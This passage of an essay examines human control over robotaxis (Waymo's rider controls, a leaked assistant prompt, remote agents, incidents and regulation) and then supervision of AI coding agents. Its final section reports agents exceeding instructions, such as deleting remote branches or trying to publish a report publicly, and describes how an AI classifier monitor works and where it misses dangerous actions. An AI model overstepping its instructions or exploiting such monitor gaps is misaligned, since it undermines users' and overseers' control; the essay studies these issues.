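Waymo riders can't steer or brake. Their most powerful command is to ask the car to pull over, which they can do without giving a reason, for example if they feel ill. As of late 2026, they can also see on a screen what the car has detected, change the destination, call a support agent and, in Waymo's newest vehicles, talk to an AI assistant.

### The screen and the buttons

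In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong reverse-engineered Waymo's app and found a draft system prompt, the standing instructions for an assistant Waymo had not yet released. She describes it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The draft lists the controls riders can use themselves, and Waymo's help pages confirm the most important ones.

| What the rider wants | How to ask | What happens |
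| --- | --- | --- |
| To end the ride early | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | The car looks for a safe place to stop |
| To go elsewhere or add a stop | The app | The car changes its route |
| To use another drop-off spot | "Pull ahead" on the screen | The car moves forward |
| To talk to a person | "Support" on the screen or in the app | An agent speaks to the rider |
| To get out of a stopped car | The inside door handle | One pull unlocks the door and a second opens it |

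The screen is supposed to help passengers understand what the car is doing on the road, according to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Learn More*. It shows a route map, the arrival time and CarView, a three-dimensional picture of what the car has perceived. A rider can check CarView to see whether the car has detected a cyclist. But if the car brakes with a cyclist, a van and two pedestrians in the picture, the rider has to guess which of them it braked for. The cause may not be in the picture, since Waymo's planner also uses unlabelled numbers that can't be drawn.

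Pulling over takes several taps on the screen. In Wong's draft, the rider opens the cabin controls, taps "Pull over" and confirms, and can still cancel afterwards. Waymo's help page *In-car features* also places the option under cabin preferences, with settings such as the temperature. Asking for confirmation is sensible because a child could otherwise end the trip by accident. But a frightened rider may not think to look for the stop command among the cabin settings.

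Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but Waymo tells riders not to use them, even after a collision or an unexpected stop. The ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or tries to sit in the driver's seat, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, so riders have a second way to stop it, though a forbidden one.

Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, has three screens. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest one, while the others may show only the trip status or the music. Riders can also switch on Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows very little about the trip. This suits people who find frequent updates annoying, but it removes most of the information that could warn them of a problem.

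### An assistant without driving data

By August 2026, the Ojai had an AI assistant called Gemini in Waymo. After pressing an icon, the rider can ask for a cooler cabin, a nearby coffee shop or information about the journey. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, the assistant can pass on a spoken request to pull over but otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route, and it "does not have access to real-time driving data". Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes it as operating "entirely independently" of the driving software, which is true except for the pull-over request.

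The assistant in the cabin is separate from the driving software and has no access to what the cameras have recorded. Its name, Gemini, could mislead riders into expecting that access, because Waymo also used Gemini to train part of the driving software.

Wong's draft, which was unreleased and more than 1,200 lines long, shows how Waymo was planning to handle this separation. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch at the time that such features "may or may not come to our rider experience". The draft instructs the assistant never to speak as if it were driving. If a rider is late and asks to go faster, the assistant should reply that it can't control the speed because the Waymo Driver (Waymo's name for its driving system) is in full control. It may offer to check the arrival time.

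For requests to stop, the reply depends on the wording:

- If a rider in a moving car asks it to stop here, the assistant explains that it can't do that itself. It directs the rider to the app to change the drop-off, or to the pull-over button if the stop is urgent.
- If the rider asks to get out *now* and the car is still on its way to the destination, the assistant replies that they can get out when it arrives. The scripted reply leaves out the pull-over button.
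- If the rider says only "Stop", the assistant explains how to end the conversation, because the draft lists this word among the commands for switching the assistant off.

The last rule is a bad one because someone who shouts "Stop!" in a moving car probably means the car, not the chatbot. The draft has a separate rule for emergencies, which directs riders to the pull-over button, and a good language model might apply that instead. But the rider would be relying on the model to apply the right rule.

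The draft's strictest rules cover the driving itself. The assistant must never explain, confirm, deny or comment on what the car has just done, and must move on at once to a general statement about safety, such as the approved reply "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." A nervous rider who says something seems close gets a warmer answer, including an assurance that the car keeps a safe distance from everything it detects.

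That assurance is the same whether or not the car has detected the cyclist beside it, so the rider can't use it to judge the present danger. It may still make the rider trust the car more. Refusing to explain would be neutral on its own, but adding the assurance works against calibrated trust.

Waymo had added the spoken pull-over request by launch, so at least some of the draft's replies about stopping must have changed. Waymo hasn't said whether the assistant is still banned from discussing driving events. Without driving data, it couldn't explain them faithfully even if it were allowed to.

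### What the separation buys and costs

Keeping a chatbot away from the planner makes sense because anyone in the cabin can talk to it, including a drunk passenger or a child, and people regularly talk language models into ignoring their instructions. In the Alpamayo experiments, a false sentence made a simulated car hit pedestrians, which showed the risk of letting words influence driving. A pull-over request is a reasonable exception because passengers can already make it with a button, and the car still chooses where to stop.

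A clear separation also makes it easier to avoid after-the-fact explanations, because an assistant that knows nothing about the driving can simply admit it.

A Waymo rider can't find out why the car braked by asking its assistant, the only part of the car that answers questions. The assistant can talk about the history of a monument outside the window but can't answer questions about particular decisions or the sensors, which participants in Molaei and colleagues' study often asked about.

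The security argument justifies stopping the assistant from sending commands to the planner, but not stopping the planner from sending information to the assistant. Waymo could build a one-way connection and begin with facts that the software can record without interpreting a neural network. The assistant could then report, for example, that the backup layer had blocked the planner's path or that the car was waiting for advice from a remote agent. On its help page, Waymo currently tells riders only that a stopped car sometimes "just needs a moment to decide how to proceed".

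This would leave the harder cases unexplained. If the planner itself chose to brake, a record of that choice wouldn't contain the reason, and the assistant might guess one from the list of nearby objects. It would need a rule like the draft's ban on speculation, preferably without the reassurance.

### People who advise the car

Waymo's remote staff can't take over the driving, even if a rider calls support. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistance agents answer questions from the car, such as how to get past a construction site, and that the car may reject their advice. The agents don't continuously watch any vehicle. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

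The US-based Event Response Team deals with crashes and emergency services. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only this team can move a stopped vehicle. It prompts the car to creep forward at 2 mph but doesn't steer.

Half of the agents work in the Philippines, which worries some US politicians. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an overseas agent, compared with 150 for an agent in the US. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay should matter less when agents only give advice, since a car that has stopped for advice can wait for it.

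A remote agent can give the car a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt.

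Markey's office uses this case to ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The lack of a US licence seems unlikely to be the problem, because the agent was in Michigan. The case is better evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, because the car had been right to stop and a person's mistake then made the situation worse.

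None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how often advice goes wrong. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote staff need to be acceptably safe together, and that it matters little whether a company calls those staff drivers or assistants. The school bus case seems to support this.

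### Eight circles in a parking lot

On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns was taking a Waymo to the airport in Phoenix when the car started driving in circles around a parking lot. He first thought a friend was playing a prank. *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (Lake, 2025) reports that a support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers and suggested the car might have a "routing issue". Johns asked whether somebody had hacked it. The agent had no option to control the car but was "trying to pull it over", and told him to use his app.

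This annoyed Johns, who later told Fortune that "this problem is between you and the car, not my phone". His annoyance is understandable, but the agent may have been directing him to the app's pull-over button. According to his spokesperson, Johns "was not immediately aware" of the button and so had no chance to use it before the agent called.

The car circled eight times, delaying Johns by five to seven minutes. Ars Technica's *I'm getting dizzy* quotes Waymo as saying that its agent "did help initiate maneuvers" that resolved the problem. The car then drove Johns to the airport, and he caught his flight. Waymo later fixed the fault in a software update, but Johns never received an explanation of the cause.

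Some people thought the news reports exaggerated. The Autopian argues that Johns was never really trapped, since the button would have stopped the car and a remote operator did stop it. The button probably would have worked, because a parking lot has plenty of places to stop and nothing suggests the car could no longer avoid obstacles. But Johns had no way of knowing that. He had ridden in a Waymo only once before, and he told ABC13 (*Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck*, 2025) that after the tenth loop he had wondered whether to jump into the driver's seat.

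Johns didn't know he could tell the car to pull over. A message on the screen reading "The car can't find its route. Tap here to pull over" would have helped him more than an explanation of the routing software. He still wanted to know the cause afterwards, and he would have needed it to decide whether to ride in a Waymo again.

### Through the cones on Highway 101

In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding back to San Francisco when their Waymo came to a construction zone on Highway 101. Slade told ABC7 that the car first tried to merge into other lanes. Then "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). A highway patrol car followed them, and they heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". Eventually the Waymo left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

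Slade could see from the signs, lights and cones that something was badly wrong, but he could not have known what the car would do next. He does not mention trying the pull-over button, and it is unclear whether it would have helped. The car would have had to find a safe place to stop, and it had just driven into a place it should have recognised as unsafe. Stopping among the cones might have endangered workers, the police and the passengers.

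Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars and temporarily stopped using freeways in several cities. The problem came back in November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on the same highway near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo emphasised that there was no collision and nobody was hurt.

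Potter describes another incident, on 6 November, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Officers had stopped traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back to waiting with the other traffic. By blocking the car, the officers had more control over it than anyone inside could have had.

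On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Before it lets the cars return, it wants evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, its second halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

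ABC News does not report whether the three cars in the closure had riders. If they did, those riders, like Slade, could do very little. The regulator could change how every Waymo in the state drove because it could act before the next trip and didn't have to find a safe place to stop. This fits the argument that people outside a car can keep it under meaningful human control, although that control came late for Slade.

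### When stopping is the danger

A button that let riders stop the car at once could kill them on a freeway. At 105 km/h (65 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², travels about 105 metres before stopping. Every driver who came up behind a robotaxi stopped in the lane would need that much clear road, and would have to realise in time that it wasn't moving. The Zoox recall showed that motorcyclists can run into a car that merely brakes hard.

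While the car looks for a safer place to stop, each minute at the same speed carries the rider another 1.75 kilometres. Waymo gives no limit on its help page for how long the search may take. According to Waymo, the car will instead stop in the road if it determines that this is the safest option.

Stopping in the lane can be the right choice, because a car that has just hit someone shouldn't drive on to find a parking space. In Santa Monica, a Waymo driving at 17 mph hit a schoolchild, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately and that a remote agent later gave it directions to the kerb.

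A car stopped on a city street can also block people who urgently need to get past. During a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger stopped sideways in the middle of a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in and drove it away. The episode lasted less than three minutes, but the ambulance had to find another route.

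Sometimes the rider needs the car to move. In San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number, according to 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic*. She told them to get out of the way. The car stayed stopped, as it should when a person is standing in front of it, which trapped her.

According to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo responded to questions about such cases by saying that riders can call emergency services or support, and can change their destination at any time. A new destination doesn't help while somebody is blocking the road. A human driver might reverse or edge forward, but a rider can't order the car to do either. Allowing this would be risky, since a rider who was angry rather than frightened could use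 the command to push through a crowd.

### Tesla and Zoox

Waymo's competitors also differ in who can step in when the car gets into trouble. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer couldn't climb in and drive it away as the officer in Austin did. Zoox's remote staff, whom it calls tacticians, give the car guidance, but the company told Markey's office that the car won't follow outdated guidance that conflicts with reality.

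Tesla gives people more direct control. Its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to Markey's office. TechYes reports that in spring 2026, most of Tesla's robotaxis still had a safety driver in the front passenger seat. An employee in the car can see the same road as the rider and hear them object, so help should come faster than it would through a call to a remote agent. But the rider still has to persuade someone else to act, and Tesla will presumably remove these employees as the service grows.

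### Which decisions a rider controls

The four-part test gives different results for different decisions in a Waymo. In the table, a dash means there is no command for the car to obey.

| Decision | Does the rider learn of it in time? | Is the information true? | Is there a command? | Does the car obey safely? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to go | Yes | Yes, normally | Change of destination | Usually |
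| Whether to continue the ride | Usually | Yes, but often incomplete | Pull over | Usually, after a delay |
| How fast to drive | Yes | Yes | None | – |
| Whether to brake suddenly | No | The rider gets no reason | None | – |
| Whether to enter a closed lane | Perhaps, if watching the road | Yes, through the window | Pull over, probably too slow | Doubtful |

Riders choose the destination and can usually end the trip, but they don't control the driving, and they have to be awake to use the control they have. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party and woke to firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. He had done nothing wrong. Passengers have no duty to watch the road, so a robotaxi has to be safe without their help.

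Better explanations would help riders most in deciding whether to continue the ride. A rider whose car has stopped for two minutes could reasonably wait if the car is getting advice from a remote agent, but might prefer to get out if a sensor has failed. Waymo could provide this information without giving riders any new command. Explanations would have helped Slade less. His car had apparently detected a problem with its lane, since it tried to merge, but it then accelerated through the cones, so it probably could not have provided a correct explanation.

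## What the law lets passengers demand

European Union law requires companies that carry passengers in driverless vehicles to offer a stop command, whereas Waymo decides for itself where to put its pull-over button and how many taps it takes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle before it goes on the market. It covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) added separate specifications for self-parking, but the rules for passengers still apply.

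How much a law gives passengers depends on whether the company must tell them what the car is doing, whether they can make it stop, whether they can reach a human, and whether the car keeps a record that could explain an event later.

### The EU's stop request

EU law entitles passengers to little information. A vehicle must give its occupants "adequate information" where safe operation or a hazard calls for it, and must signal when it is about to make a safety stop. These rules cover what the car is doing, but no clause requires it to tell passengers why. The vehicle must also immediately signal major failures to the occupants, an operator on board "or" a remote operator. A manufacturer could read that "or" as permission to alert only its remote staff.

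The requirement for a stop command is more definite. Occupants must have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brakes to a standstill in the safest possible place. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless there is a severe failure. The regulation doesn't limit how long the vehicle may spend looking for a place to stop. It requires unambiguous signs for the system that calls a remote operator but not for the stop command, so a stop button placed among the temperature controls might comply.

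In an emergency, passengers must be able to get out of the stationary vehicle. Otherwise, the vehicle may drive on once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. That rule works for a broken sensor, but if a passenger asked to stop because the car had just driven through a row of cones, the checks might find nothing wrong. The regulation gives the passenger no say in whether the trip resumes.

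Passengers have a right to call a human only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator. The vehicle must then have an audiovisual link and cameras that show the operator the cabin and the surroundings. The regulation sets no time limit for answering the call.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving goes further. It requires "technical supervision" by a person who can deactivate the vehicle and who must contact the occupants without delay when it enters a minimal risk state. Passengers therefore don't have to find the right button to reach someone. But the rule might not have helped Mike Johns in the Phoenix parking lot, because his car kept circling instead of stopping.

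The EU also requires an operating manual with instructions for occupants in case of failures. Manufacturers must make it available to the owner, the transport company, any operators and the authorities, but the requirement does not cover occupants.

### The UN, the UK and California

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as a common set of safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. Countries can write one version, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, would let participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

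Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. The earliest it could be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027.

The UN rules require clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by the FIA, which represents motoring clubs. Such guidance could help a passenger form a mental model before a trip, but it doesn't explain why the car made a particular stop. Two summaries of the rules, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* and the lawyer Gardner's (2026) *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, don't mention a stop command for passengers.

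The UN text is vague about remote staff. It refers to remote support 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which describes a proposal to add the missing definitions. The drafters also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". According to a proposed note in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they meant both terms to refer to help with a decision, such as how to pass an obstacle, while the software keeps driving. Help of this kind does not give passengers a person to talk to.

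Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not itself give passengers a stop command or a right to an explanation. It requires a licensed operator to deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is responsible for the driving. It also creates permits for passenger services, whose holders must publish reports on how they safeguard passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. The Act is mostly a framework, and Gardner wrote in July 2026 that the government still had to develop secondary legislation on vehicle approval, operator licensing and monitoring. That legislation may give passengers more rights.

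California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires driverless cars to have a two-way link that lets passengers talk with a remote operator. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, also requires each company to submit a passenger safety plan explaining how it will teach passengers about the technology and how they can contact the company during a ride. Neither agency appears to guarantee that passengers can order the car to stop.

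California gives emergency officials more power over self-driving cars than it gives passengers. A law that took effect in July 2026 requires that officials be able to speak to a remote operator from beside the car, and lets them order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area.

| Question | EU | UN Regulation No. 185 | UK | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information for passengers? | Hazards and safety stops | General guidance | Left to later rules and permits | Introduction to the technology |
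| Stop command? | Yes, as a request | None in the summaries | Left to later rules and permits | No explicit right |
| Human contact? | If the safety concept includes remote operators | Unclear | Operator must deal with problems | Yes |
| Record of events? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with details to follow | Yes, for collisions |

### A record that could explain the braking

The EU's record-keeping rules come closest to requiring an explanation. The driving system must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres, safety stops and exchanges with a remote operator. For each, it must store the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". It must keep events such as the start of a lane change only if they happen in the 30 seconds before a more serious event.

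Suppose an EU-approved car had Zoox's fault and braked hard because it wrongly predicted that a motorcycle would hit it from behind. The record might show the start of an emergency manoeuvre, with "predicted rear collision" as the reason. That entry would be faithful if the software that triggered the braking wrote it, and much more informative than "Slowing for traffic" on a screen.

The entry wouldn't explain why the software predicted a collision. Engineers would need to rerun the scene from the sensor data to find out, and the EU's list doesn't include that data. California's vehicle code requires companies to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years, but this rule wouldn't apply if the motorcyclist had swerved and missed the car. The EU covers more kinds of event, but California requires better evidence when there is a crash.

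Both leave out some of what passengers complain about. Circling a parking lot isn't on the EU's list of events, so the required record of Johns' ride might have begun only when the remote agent intervened. A passenger's request to stop isn't on the list either. A car that obeys the request records a safety stop, perhaps with the request as the reason, but a car that ignores it doesn't have to record anything, even though that is when the passenger would most need evidence.

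The regulation also doesn't give passengers a right to see the record. It leaves access to other EU and national laws. Anyone with access must be able to read the data easily through a standard port, but when they retrieve it together with the crash recorder's data, the record must not include the date or anything that identifies the vehicle or its user. This protects privacy, but the resulting data suits an investigator who wants to know what the car did, rather than a passenger who wants to know what happened on a particular trip.

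The UN rules also require a data recorder, which Gardner expects to support investigations and accountability and to be useful to insurers and enforcement authorities. But a passenger wondering whether to stay in the car can't wait for an investigation. That passenger needs an explanation during the ride, and it can be much shorter, such as "The car braked for a predicted collision, there was none, and it is safe to continue."

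### A dispute over who sees the evidence

Carmakers worry about these records even when only regulators receive them. In comments to NHTSA on the draft UN rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a lobby group for manufacturers, objected that safety documents, incident reports and recorder data would together create "an extensive evidentiary record". People who sue a company in the United States can demand many of its internal documents, so the Alliance wants protection against safety analyses being used as admissions in court. It also fears that the documents would reveal trade secrets.

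The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for a file that describes how a company designs and tests its software, but weak for a single line about why a car stopped. The worry about lawsuits may also be justified, since engineers who expect a lawyer to read every analysis may write less candidly. But an injured passenger needs evidence, and without disclosure the company would control nearly all of it.

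The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants incident reports to also state whether the car was outside the conditions it was designed for, whether a system failed, whether the car began a safety stop and whether remote staff helped. It also wants companies to report how many miles their cars drive, because nobody can judge a crash count without knowing the distance. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans agreed that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

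These reports would help show how often companies' remote staff intervene, which no company would disclose to Senator Markey's office. But even Consumer Reports does not ask that passengers receive anything after a strange ride.

### Rights to an explanation in general law

EU law contains two broader rights to an explanation, and both fit a refused loan much better than a braking car.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied,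 and that a complex formula is not enough. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be one acceptable method.

That is close to a faithful counterfactual explanation. A passenger in a braking car would also like one, but may not be able to demand it under the GDPR, which concerns the use of personal data to make decisions about people. The braking is automated and can have a significant effect if it injures someone, but a car that brakes for a motorcycle uses data about the road and would do the same whoever was inside. The right would apply much more naturally if a company's software banned a rider after analysing their behaviour.

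The GDPR's ordinary right of access may be more useful. Passengers can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which could include their route, cabin recordings and the time they pressed the stop button. The data could document what happened to them without revealing why the planner acted as it did.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't cover driving software for cars. The right is limited to high-risk systems that the Act lists, in areas such as employment, education and credit, and it applies when an organisation uses a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The article expressly excludes one of the listed areas, critical infrastructure, which includes systems that manage road traffic.

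Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Those requirements don't include Article 86, the right to an explanation. The Commission could still add such a right to the vehicle approval rules, but the AI Act doesn't give passengers one now.

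### Why passengers may only ask

The EU regulation doesn't give a reason for limiting passengers to a stop request, but its other provisions suggest several. Even trained operators may not drive the vehicle while the software is in charge. If a vehicle also has a driver's seat, control may switch between human and software only when it is stationary. Letting an unprepared passenger steer or brake in moving traffic would defeat the purpose of these rules.

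Other people's safety is another likely reason. The software may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside, but a passenger in control might. An instant stop could also hurt fellow passengers. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the regulation normally limits acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s², well below the braking in an emergency stop. Manufacturers must also describe how they protect the vehicle against unauthorised interventions.

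These are good reasons to keep passengers from controlling the brakes, but weaker reasons to stop them from changing the destination, which the regulation doesn't count as part of driving. It allows operators to change the route and the stopping points, and a passenger in a private robotaxi could safely do the same. A general right to change the destination would need an exception for shared shuttles, where one passenger's change would take the others out of their way.

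The case for giving passengers better information is stronger, because doing so doesn't require the car to obey any new command. A law could require the car to confirm that it received a stop request, show where it intends to stop and record the request even if it can't comply. It could also entitle passengers to the recorded reason for any emergency manoeuvre or safety stop on their own trip. The EU already requires cars to store that reason, so sending it to the passenger should cost little.

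Companies might respond by recording vague reasons such as "safety event". Regulators could discourage this by checking a sample of the reasons against the sensor data, as they would for any other safety record. A short reason could still confuse some passengers, but it would give someone like Johns the explanation he never received.

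## Explanations, approvals and stop commands in software agents

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act on a person's behalf, for example by writing and running code, sending email or buying things. An agent that is about to delete a file can usually wait for its user's permission, while a car that has to brake can't wait for its passenger's. The agent's user often has time to read an explanation before it acts and can often stop the action with a command, whereas robotaxi passengers usually can't do either.

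The AI company Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. These figures may not apply to agents that shop or answer email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public programming interface, and that no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

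### Three ways to supervise an agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, and they can be on the programmer's own computer or on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Three designs could give a user the chance to prevent this:

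- *Plan review.* The agent looks at the branches without changing anything and lists the ones it intends to delete. It starts only after the user has approved or corrected the list.
- *Approval of risky steps.* The agent starts at once but pauses before each command that could do harm. The user reads the command and allows or refuses it.
- *Interruption.* The agent works without asking, and the user can stop it at any time. This helps only if the user notices the problem before the agent issues the command.

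A plan explains several actions in advance, but it is faithful only if the agent follows it. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A user who had approved the plan to upload the report would not have approved publishing it there. Requiring approval for risky steps can catch such a change of plan if somebody reads the request.

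### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a user who read every request closely might approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A rejected plan may mean only that the user prefers another approach.

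To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Anthropic also gave these commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions.

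| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low rate, because they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. That fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

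They may have been less careful than they would be at work, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because auto mode makes its agent more practical for long tasks. But its customers' settings suggest that many of them don't want to read requests either. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking. Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Reading every request closely for that long would be exhausting.

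*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes giving people more say as the risk rises. An AI system could handle routine matters alone, would need human supervision for moderately risky ones, and would only assist a human decision-maker when the risk is high, as in surgery. The paper also says that the human's decision must affect the outcome. The testers' decisions appeared to affect the outcome, but 86% of the testers still approved the dangerous command, so giving a person the final word is not enough for meaningful control.

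The experiment didn't vary how the requests explained the commands, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch errors or only make them more likely to approve. Silva and colleagues' navigation experiment, however, suggests that the form of an explanation affects how often people accept wrong advice.

### A second model as the approver

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without being checked, and the user can review and reverse the edits later. For most other actions, such as commands that reach outside the project, a language model decides whether to block them. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at greater length only if that judgement was to block the action.

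Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's messages, because the agent might write a persuasive justification, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier got worse at judging cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions.

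The agent's account of its own behaviour seems to have done more harm than good for this reviewer. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the reviewer was a language model. The added material also contained much more than explanations, so its length may have been part of the problem.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. It missed 17% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

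When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user. If it is running where no user can answer, the process ends, much as a Level 4 car stops by itself when it can't continue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.

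In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier may well protect these users better than they protected themselves, but they now learn of fewer decisions before the agent carries them out. They can still add rules about what the agent may do. Anthropic holds much of the remaining control, since it writes the default rules and the instructions for applying them. The company still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

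### Who interrupts, and why

Anthropic's study of interruptions dates from February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

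Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. The technology site The Decoder emphasises that the increase in interruptions is small compared with the freedom these users give the agent. The figures fit both readings, because Anthropic didn't count the errors users failed to notice.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

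The median turn took about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. People were also less involved in complex tasks, where errors are probably harder to spot. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex.

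### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

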